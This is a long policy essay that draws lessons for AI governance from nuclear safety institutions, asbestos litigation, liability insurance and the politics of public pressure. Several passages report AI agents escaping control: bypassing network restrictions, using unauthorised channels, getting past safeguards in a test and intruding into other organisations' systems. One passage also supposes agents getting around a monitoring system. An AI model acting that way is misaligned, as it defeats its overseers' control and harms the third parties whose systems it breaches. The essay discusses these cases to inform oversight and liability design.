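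The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse counts against the strongest version of Perrow's theory. The operators worked out what was wrong in twenty minutes, and a short instruction based on their experience would probably have prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow could answer that some other combination of faults would eventually have caused an accident. INPO cannot rule that out, but it can make the same combination less likely to surprise operators twice.

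### An institute for AI

David Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed a similar body for AI in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. His proposal followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. He thinks regulation has two jobs. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid them, which INPO does. The other is to impose rules and punish companies that break them. In his view, some companies and the Trump administration fear the second job so much that they resist both.

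Victor wants the largest AI companies working in the United States to form a consortium whose experts would inspect every member, and to expand it abroad later. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, makes a similar case in Live Science. He proposes that AI companies test each other's most advanced models before release, share safety information, and agree on capabilities that none of them will build. Independent auditors would check compliance, backed by government enforcement. Elon Musk has also suggested peer review before release.

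Two other AI executives have made proposals that differ from INPO. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for "embedded evaluators" who would work inside AI companies and check that the companies understand the risks. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind outlined a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The table compares INPO with the existing arrangements these two plans most resemble.

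| | Who inspects | Who learns the results | What can happen to a company that does not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its staff and people from other plants | The company and its insurer | Pressure from other chief executives, then suspension |
| NRC resident inspectors | Government employees who work at one plant | The public, in most cases | Fines, or an order to shut down |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | The company, and the public if there is a penalty | Fines, or expulsion from the business |

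Amodei's evaluators would be closest to resident inspectors, because they would see a company's daily work rather than visit occasionally. Victor objects that they would lack independence. That depends on who pays them and can dismiss them, which for the NRC's inspectors is the government. An evaluator who knows only one company would also struggle to judge whether its precautions were better or worse than its competitors'. INPO's teams can make that comparison because they visit every plant.

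### Would AI companies inspect each other?

American power companies had little to lose by helping each other in 1979. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices approved by state officials, so a company in Ohio gained no customers from a breakdown in Pennsylvania. They have kept cooperating since some regions introduced competition, though members still do not share data about power markets.

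AI developers have been fierce rivals from the start. To judge whether a company can control a model, a reviewer may need to know how the company trained it, which competitors would also like to know. Victor accepts that few companies would lend their best people or risk their secrets. He would instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay. That would protect secrets better but lose one of INPO's main benefits, because permanent inspectors do not take what they learn back to a company.

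Oil, another competitive industry, has already tried to copy INPO. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven people and caused an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and advised against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. The oil companies put their Center for Offshore Safety under the American Petroleum Institute anyway. INPO does not lobby because it thinks promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility. An AI consortium that campaigned against legislation would have the same credibility problem as the oil companies' centre.

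A regulator also backed INPO. Victor told KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that when self-regulation has succeeded, it has nearly always been because a government was ready to step in, and he sees Washington's reluctance to regulate AI as a huge risk. No American agency licenses AI models, so a developer that ignored a bad review would not face an order like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

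Nuclear companies also had good reason to think that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules for everyone, and the public did not distinguish much between utilities. It is less clear that one AI company's accident would hurt the others. If one developer's system causes a blackout, its customers can move to a rival within days, and the rival may benefit. A disaster bad enough to bring in strict laws would hurt every developer, but they would have to take that prospect seriously beforehand to cooperate in time.

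Victor thinks that Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI are keener on common rules than Microsoft or Meta, and he doubts that the incidents so far are serious enough to produce a real system of self-regulation. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, points out that nobody disputes the need for rigorous safety in aircraft, but there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI.

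An important company that refused to join could undermine the consortium, because the others would fear falling behind it. INPO never had this problem, partly because insurance made staying out costly. FINRA avoids it because American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join. Compulsory membership is the best argument for Hassabis's model, but it would need legislation that Victor thinks Washington is unwilling to pass. It would also make it easier for big companies to burden small ones with expensive standards. Bhardwaj concedes that a private body could turn into a cartel, and thinks it works only with public oversight.

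Safety and profit were also easier to reconcile in nuclear power. Utilities earned more when their reactors broke down less often, so much of INPO's advice paid for itself. AI developers have a similar incentive to prevent harm from ordinary use, because customers want reliable products. Their incentive to prevent loss of control is weaker, because being careful may mean delaying a valuable model while a competitor releases one.

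INPO's experience is also mainly with running a mature technology. Victor told KPBS that AI adds the risk of inventing something dangerous, and he thinks genetic engineering is a better guide to that risk. Fukushima showed that reviewers who concentrate on how people operate a system can overlook a flaw in its design.

Even so, peer reviewers could examine models that a company uses only internally, where loss of control might begin, and check how well the company guards them against theft. Outside pressure cannot provide these checks. The public would not see the findings, just as it never sees INPO's reports, so a government that wanted to act on the findings would need the right to read them.

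INPO's exchange of fault reports would be the easiest part of it to copy. If a developer discovered that its AI agents had found a way around a monitoring system, it could describe the method to other developers in confidence without revealing how it trained the model. They could then test their own systems for the same weakness, which is what Dunn wanted the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to be able to do in 1978. Such an exchange would work best for failures that happen first on a small scale, as the one at Davis-Besse did, and would help little against a disaster that no smaller failure preceded.

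## Who pays for the harm: asbestos lawsuits, nuclear insurance and AI

When inspectors fail to prevent an accident, somebody has to pay for the damage. American courts worked out who would pay for the harm from asbestos only after many thousands of people had fallen ill. Congress settled most of that question for nuclear power in 1957, when the industry had barely started.

### Borel's case

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that at the end of the day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In October 1969 he sued eleven companies whose materials he had used. Surgeons removed his right lung four months later, and doctors diagnosed mesothelioma. He died before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

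She won, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). According to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, this was the first time an American appeal court had upheld such a judgment against an asbestos manufacturer.

The judges accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it. But they held that it was unreasonably dangerous without a proper warning, because a worker has "a right to decide whether to expose himself to the risk". This duty to warn covered only dangers that a manufacturer could have foreseen, but the judges expected a manufacturer to know what an expert would know, keep up with research and test its own products. None of these companies had ever warned insulators about asbestosis or tested how the dust affected them.

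A manufacturer also could not simply rely on reassuring research by others. A 1945 study of insulators in naval shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe, but 95 per cent of the men had done it for less than ten years, too short a time for the disease to show.

Latency also made it impossible to say whose dust had killed Borel, since all 33 years of his exposure had contributed. The jury put the damages at $79,436. Four companies had already settled for a total of about $21,000, and the trial judge made the remaining six "jointly and severally" liable for the rest, so Borel's widow could collect all of it from any one of them. The rule spares victims the impossible task of proving each company's share of the harm, but it can make one company pay for harm that others mostly caused.

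### The papers in the carton

Much of the evidence in Borel's case came from published medical research. A few years later, the plaintiffs' lawyer Ron Motley found executives' private correspondence in a carton of documents that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. In 1935 Simpson had written to a lawyer at another company that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

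Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) recounts that Motley shared the papers in 1978 with other lawyers and a *Los Angeles Times* reporter. A member of Congress also obtained them, and hearings followed. The power to demand a company's files may have been the most useful thing about these lawsuits, since it let the public and other victims learn what the industry had known. That benefit depends on the files becoming public, and the article criticizes judges for often letting companies keep such evidence secret.

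### Where $70 billion went

RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) is the fullest account of the lawsuits and drew on confidential data from both sides. By the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had claimed compensation, and defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion.

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other costs | $19 billion | 27% |
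| Claimants | $30 billion | 42% |

Dividing the last figure by the number of claimants gives an average of about $41,000 each, although people with cancer generally received much more than people with scarring. The share reaching victims had earlier been even lower, at 37 cents of every dollar, according to RAND research cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread*.

By the late 1990s more than nine in ten new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and many of these claimants could still live normally. If they waited until they were seriously ill, they could lose the right to sue, because in many states the time limit starts when a doctor finds scarring. Some courts solved this by letting people register a claim and leave it inactive until their health got worse. Where courts did not, companies paid large numbers of people who were not yet ill, and lawyers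 on both sides worried that too little money would be left for those who developed cancer later.

### Manville's bankruptcy and the trusts

Johns-Manville, one of Borel's six defendants, had roughly 30 per cent of the American asbestos market, as Lederer (2005) told the Senate. It filed for bankruptcy in 1982, which under American law stops all lawsuits against a company while it works out a plan with its creditors. In 1988 the company emerged from bankruptcy and a new trust took over its asbestos debts. By 2002 the trust had received 558,104 claims.

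Congress wrote asbestos trusts into bankruptcy law in 1994. A company puts assets into a trust, the court directs all present and future asbestos claims to that trust, and the company continues operating free of those claims. At least three-quarters of the current claimants must support the plan. People who have not yet fallen ill cannot vote, but the court appoints someone to represent them.

By 2011 there were 60 asbestos trusts with almost $37 billion. They decide claims without a trial, by checking a person's work and medical history and applying a fixed value for each disease. According to GAO, they paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion from 1988 to 2010. That is an average of about $5,300 per claim, but a typical person received more because one victim can claim from several trusts.

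The payments are small because trustees have to keep money for people who will fall ill later, and most trusts therefore pay only a percentage of each claim's value. The Manville trust ran short almost immediately, and its chairman called proportional payment "unfortunately necessary" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Drugwatch, a commercial website for people considering claims, gives the trust's rate for 2025 as 5.1 per cent. At that rate, someone with a claim valued at $300,000 would receive $15,300.

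As companies went bankrupt, at least 73 of them by mid-2004, claimants' lawyers turned to businesses that were less involved, such as firms whose buildings had contained asbestos. RAND counted at least 8,400 defendants, in 75 of the 83 industries in the US government's classification.

### Nuclear insurance, layer by layer

In the 1950s, American utilities and reactor manufacturers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Congress set that limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and in return required a guaranteed fund for victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the fund works today.

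The first layer is ordinary insurance. Each plant must carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The second layer comes from the rest of the industry, and nobody pays into it until an accident happens. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor, plus a further 5 per cent if that is not enough. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more money and where it should come from.

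Here is how an accident at one reactor that did $50 billion of damage to the public would work out:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's own insurance | A pool of private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective payment | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.8 billion |
| Above the cap | Whoever Congress decides | $33.7 billion |

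The law limits other owners' retrospective payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so they would need more than six years to pay the full amount.

The Congressional Research Service makes a similar comparison with Fukushima, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. Because three reactors released radiation there, the Service counts the second layer of coverage three times, which gives an American limit of $47.8 billion. More than $42 billion in damage would remain above that limit for Congress to consider.

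Victims of a severe release would have one large advantage over Borel, because the reactor's owner has to accept all the liability, even if a supplier was at fault, and give up most of its legal defences. When the governor advised families to leave the area around Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave out money for living expenses. They later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Payments and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer of insurance. No American accident has reached the second layer.

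European countries have a similar system with less money. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the accident happened adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add another €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap on liability a subsidy, because a reactor's owner does not have to insure against the worst accidents and so can sell electricity more cheaply. Supporters reply that the act ensures that victims are paid quickly and has cost taxpayers little.

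The critics are right in principle, but the size of the subsidy depends on a probability nobody knows well. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that exceeds the cap by $50 billion. The expected cost above the cap is then $500,000 a year per reactor, or less than a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. If the accident is ten times as likely, the expected cost is $5 million, several times the premium for the first layer. A private insurer would charge more than these averages because it would have to keep a huge sum available for an accident that might never happen. No claims have exceeded the cap so far, but that would most likely be true at either probability, so it does not show that the subsidy is small.

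If the cap were simply abolished, a reactor's owner would go bankrupt, as Manville did, before paying $50 billion. Its victims would probably get less than the $16.3 billion that the industry now has to provide. Requiring more insurance would help them more. The gap is widest for reactors below 100 megawatts, which are exempt from the second layer and need at most $74 million of cover. The government pays for damage between that amount and a cap of $560 million.

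### Why the threat of a lawsuit is often weak

A lawsuit can protect people only if a company expects it beforehand and takes more care. A long delay before the harm appears makes this much less likely. Suppose that a factory's dust will cause $100 million of harm in 40 years. At the 3 per cent discount rate that EPA used for asbestos, preventing that harm is worth about $31 million today. But a company that wants an 8 per cent return will value the future bill at only $4.6 million. If half of the victims will be unable to prove who harmed them, the figure falls to $2.3 million. The company would then refuse to spend $10 million on ventilation that is worth three times as much to society. The managers who decide this will also have retired by the time anyone sues.

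A very large harm creates a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $10 million a year. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

The spread of asbestos lawsuits to minor defendants weakened deterrence further. RAND argues that business leaders have no reason to change their behavior if they think it has little to do with what they pay. The lawsuits of the 1970s may still have discouraged companies from using asbestos, but they came too late to protect people who had already inhaled it.

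Nuclear insurance deals with two of these weaknesses. A premium turns a possible bill in the distant future into a certain one this year, and the industry's pool is larger than most single companies could afford. But insurance does little to help trace the cause of an illness. Owners give up some legal defences, but they can still argue that something else made the person ill, and a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. The system is therefore much better at paying for evacuations and ruined property than for cancers that appear twenty years later.

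### Trout's proposal for AI

If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the damage could easily exceed what its developer owned. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes a version of the nuclear system for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event involved something like a biological weapon or critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would be:

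- strict, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness
- exclusive, so that they could claim only from the developer and not from businesses that used its model
- limited by a cap, set well above what the developer could pay from its own assets
- insured, because the law would require it.

Trout expects that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. The company that succeeds by moving fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. The insurance requirement would also correct this bias, because the company's premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the danger.

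Insurers would have few past disasters to learn from, so they would need to study how failures happen and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers inspect plants. Trout also expects them to pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Competing insurers usually avoid such spending because it also helps their rivals, but for risks this large they would have to pool their money instead of competing. He presents this as a complement to regulation.

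The amounts may be the hardest part to copy. After almost seventy years, private insurers will cover a nuclear site for only $500 million, which is 0.25 per cent of $200 billion. The rest of the nuclear fund comes from the operators of 95 reactors. If five AI developers had to provide $200 billion between them, each would owe $40 billion for an accident at a rival. The largest technology companies might survive that, but a smaller developer would not. Either the cap would have to be much lower, or the government would have to cover most of the risk. Trout envisages a government scheme for risks that nobody can insure.

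Insurers would also struggle to price AI coverage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel for AI liability, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. If insurers are guessing too, a developer can learn little from its premium about how dangerous its model is. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but if criminals shut down a power grid with some help from a chatbot, lawyers could argue for years about whether the developer had caused it.

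The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents caused by theft or sabotage, so victims do not have to show that the plant's owner was more to blame than the saboteur. A similar rule for misuse would suit AI and give developers a strong reason to guard their models and test their safeguards.

If only the developer is liable, however, a hospital or power company that installed a model carelessly would pay nothing for a critical occurrence. Trout argues that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm, and that their customers can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. This argument is more convincing when a model escapes its developer's control than when a customer connects it to the wrong equipment.

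### Weil's proposal: charge for the near miss

Insurance cannot pay for a disaster that destroys the insurers or leaves nobody to compensate. Trout writes that work on AI liability generally neglects catastrophic losses, and names the legal scholar Gabriel Weil as the exception. Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for such risks in advance through punitive damages, which exceed what the victim lost. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of that catastrophe.

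Suppose a developer releases an AI agent without proper safeguards. The agent has a 1 in 10 chance of doing $10 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million, which the developer can ignore because it could never pay the full bill. If a court added $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would pay an extra $10 million on average and would have a reason to install the safeguards.

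This would cover risks that no insurer can, and it would not have to wait for the disaster. But the right amount depends on the probability of disaster. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the charge should be $1 billion, and if it were 1 in a million, $10 million. No jury could determine from present evidence which probability is correct. American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts have traditionally reserved them for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that few awards much larger than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in this example is ten times the compensation.

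The proposal also depends on a warning accident harming someone enough that they sue. The 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse reactor closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, but it damaged nothing outside the plant, so nobody would have had grounds to sue. Regulators could require companies to report such incidents, which lawsuits cannot do.

### Is existing law enough?

A simpler view is that companies already have good reason not to sell dangerous AI. In a 2026 interview Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said, "If the product is not safe, just don't release it." His remark doesn't explain what would stop a company that disagreed about what was safe, but ordinary liability law might. decadeseven, a blog whose author has worked with the aviation industry, compares AI with cars. Courts already ask whether a carmaker could have foreseen an injury and prevented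 it at reasonable cost, and the prospect of claims encourages testing and recalls. Courts could ask the same questions about AI.

The comparison works best for harm from ordinary use. Car accidents happen often, the injuries appear at once, and investigators can examine the brakes. Some harm from AI is similar, such as bad medical advice that injures a patient within days. Gradual harm to a teenager who has used several companies' chatbots would be closer to Borel's case, with many possible causes and years of exposure to each.

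Delaying a product's release would not prevent loss of control during development either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's research agents got past their safeguards during a cybersecurity test and broke into other organisations' systems. Those organisations could sue for their losses, but OpenAI could not have paid if the damage had been catastrophic.

It is also unclear how far existing American law applies to AI. Courts have not settled whether every AI system is legally a "product", as an asbestos blanket is. In 2025 a federal judge let a case over alleged design defects in Character.AI's chatbot app proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims over AI under federal law, but it is still only a proposal, according to decadeseven. California has enacted a narrower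 rule that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute that they caused the harm.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective or that it caused the injury when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. People whose injuries take a long time to appear have up to 25 years to claim instead of the usual ten.

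Those rules would have helped many asbestos victims, although 25 years is shorter than the average latency of mesothelioma. The rules do not require AI developers to carry insurance, so if a company caused more damage than it could pay for, its victims would be in much the same position as Manville's.

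## When public pressure produced rules, and what that implies for AI

Compulsory insurance and strict liability exist only where a legislature has voted for them, and most rules proposed for AI would also need legislation. Neither public pressure nor disaster alone explains every time governments acted against asbestos or radiation, although campaigners tend to think that pressure makes governments act and sceptics say that only a disaster does.

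The table compares seven of those occasions. A "safer option" is a substitute for the hazard or an affordable way to reduce it, such as ventilation. "Industry interest" means the companies or agencies responsible for the hazard had something to gain from rules. The entries are rough judgements. A court case or a television film counts as "partly" a focusing event, because it drew attention to the harm without being an accident.

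| Episode | Identifiable victims | Focusing event | Independent measurement | Organised group | Safer option | Official body able to act | Industry interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British dust rules, 1931 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Radium protection, 1925–41 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| US reactor licensing and insurance, 1954–57 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
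| Test ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Three Mile Island reforms, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British asbestos licences and limits, 1984 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US asbestos ban, 1989 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Only two factors, a safer option and an official body, were at least partly present in all seven decisions in the table. A clear focusing event preceded two of the decisions, and a strong campaign preceded three.

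### The cases that do not fit

Britain's 1931 asbestos rules came from an official inquiry, with almost no public campaign. Government inspectors did the research, and manufacturers accepted rules that didn't cover much of their workforce.

Three Mile Island changed policy even though nobody has proved that it killed anyone. The accident frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania, and other utilities with reactors could imagine losing one the same way.

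Congress passed laws to license and insure civilian reactors before any had harmed the American public. People already knew from Hiroshima what radiation could do, and the industry wanted a law capping its liability.

The American asbestos ban of 1989 is the opposite case. The EPA had ample evidence of harm, but a court still overturned most of the ban.

### What seven cases can prove

The main weakness of this comparison is that rules followed in all seven cases. Even if every one of them had an official body behind it, cases where no rules followed may have had one too. Britain, for example, had factory inspectors in 1898, but for thirty years they did nothing effective about asbestos.

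There are also too few cases. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so many explanations fit seven episodes equally well. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each episode ended, so it is tempting to pick out a condition that seems to have mattered.

Comparing each decision with the years just before it gives somewhat better evidence, because most conditions stayed the same. In 1910 Britain already had dead workers, inspectors and ventilation fans, but doctors could still blame every case on tuberculosis or another dust. By 1981 a committee had finished its recommendations on asbestos, and the 1982 film made them hard to ignore. In 1959 Eisenhower had proposed banning only atmospheric tests, but the treaty had to wait until Khrushchev accepted that idea. The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 did no harm and led to no changes, unlike the one at Three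 Mile Island.

The last condition to be met was different each time. Public pressure seems to have helped most when officials already had a workable proposal but no strong reason to hurry. It achieved less when they had no proposal that the other side would accept, as was the case between 1958 and 1963.

### Theories of how attention becomes law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained this pattern using three largely independent "streams": officials come to see something as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes. A new policy becomes possible when the three come together in a "window" that may soon close. According to *During Disaster* (2021), Kingdon thought problems "need a little push", which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

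His theory fits the British rules of 1984 and the test ban well, since in both cases the eventual solution had been available for years. It fits 1931 less well, because officials and manufacturers settled the matter without a noticeable change in public mood. The theory is also hard to refute, because after any law passes, a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment. It is less useful as a forecast than as advice to have a proposal ready.

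Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the idea of a focusing event to a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or reveals a danger of worse harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate a field. Some interest groups then try to widen the debate while others try to contain it.

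Asbestos disease hardly ever produces an event of this kind, which helps explain why it got so little attention. But an event does not guarantee a law. Birkland argues in *After Disaster* that the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress because the damage was so visible, while Three Mile Island had "less concrete results" in a debate that was already polarised. This is consistent with the table, because the main reforms of 1979 came from the NRC and the industry, which did not need Congress to pass a law. A polarised legislature matters less when a regulator already has the power to act.

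Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public interest in a problem goes through a cycle. Experts worry first, then the public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving the problem. Interest declines as people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and another issue takes its place. Hogwood (1985) checked this against the history of American government and found that officials usually create or reorganise agencies during or just after the peak of public concern.

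The movement against nuclear fallout shrank after 1963, much as Downs would predict, and the nuclear industry founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. Downs's account fits asbestos badly, because British newspapers and television returned to asbestos for nearly twenty years, perhaps because people kept falling ill, and the American ban of 2024 did not follow a wave of public alarm.

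These theories explain little about the long periods when policy doesn't change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed them to "policy monopolies", as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, in which a small group controls how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. Policy then stays the same until something breaks the group's control. The AEC had such a monopoly over fallout until outside scientists and parents collected their own evidence, which is why independent measurement can matter even when it doesn't prove that anyone became ill.

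### The intrusions and the employees' letter

AI had a focusing event in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed network restrictions and communicated through unauthorised channels. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. OpenAI later called the incident a warning about increasingly capable agents.

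Nobody died in the intrusion, but *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events can matter because they reveal possible future harm. The intrusion resembles Three Mile Island in that respect, though it was less visible. Nobody had to leave home, and most people could not see for themselves what had gone wrong.

In the same month, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter, which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

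Linus Pauling's 1958 petition demanded an end to nuclear testing, but no treaty was possible until governments could detect one another's explosions. In their letter, the employees ask first for the AI equivalent of those detectors and do not yet ask anyone to slow down. A company can endorse that request without giving up anything today, so the endorsements are weak evidence that either company would accept a slowdown.

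In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than people, "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, gained about 100 new volunteers a week after the Hugging Face intrusion and 681 in the week Coxon resigned, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. In Kingdon's terms, Coxon, who gave up his job, may have been a better symbol than a technical report.

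### Public opinion

A survey of 2,140 American adults in late September found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue. But the Democrats had little advantage, since 39 per cent trusted neither party on AI.

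Votes in November's congressional elections are better evidence of how much people care about AI than survey answers, because people can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

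The exit poll combined two issues in one question, so a voter angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI. Congress has so far found electricity bills easier to address. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from data centres' energy costs. In early December the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on which safety proposals could become law.

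### The campaigns, and the freeze they copy

Campaigns against AI are growing, but their protests are still small. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days in September 2025. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the company did not respond. More than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and hundreds marched there in November. By comparison, Women Strike for Peace claimed 50,000 participants on a single day in 1961.

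Irreplaceable, an American group launched in August, has tried to build a wider coalition. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen among the partners for a national walkout on 20 October. In December the group began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, for a halt to all frontier AI development.

Critics question whether the movement is grassroots. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week and does not name its donors. Supporters' worries can be sincere even if organisers are paid, and the poll found those worries well beyond any campaign's membership. But keeping donors secret gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the group.

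Irreplaceable's campaign is modelled on the American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from a book against the AI industry, recommends the same approach. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, published a four-page proposal that anyone could understand. Local votes on a freeze eventually covered about a third of American voters, and in 1982 about a million people rallied for it in New York.

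The nuclear freeze movement never got a freeze, although polls showed at least 70 per cent support. The House of Representatives passed a symbolic resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Every major Democratic candidate for president supported the idea in 1984, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states. *Freeze AI!* argues that the movement still pushed Reagan towards arms control and gave Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to negotiate cuts, which eventually reduced both arsenals by more than 80 per cent.

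That is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of Gorbachev, who took power only in 1985. Rothman (2026) scorns the comparison in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

The most important detail for AI campaigners may be that Forsberg's freeze applied to both superpowers. A pause in the United States alone would invite Trump's objection that China would gain an advantage. A joint pause would answer that objection, but only if each country could check what the other was training, as the employees requested.

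### What governments did

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls against hacking by their own products, an internal team to check that those products work as intended, outside auditors, and an independent board committee. Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* points out that it does not mention government oversight.

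The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also began as self-policing, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant that ignored the institute. A company that breaks this accord faces no comparable penalty.

States have gone further. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, then signed a narrower one the next year that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed laws on frontier developers. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, testing models, ordering their withdrawal and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

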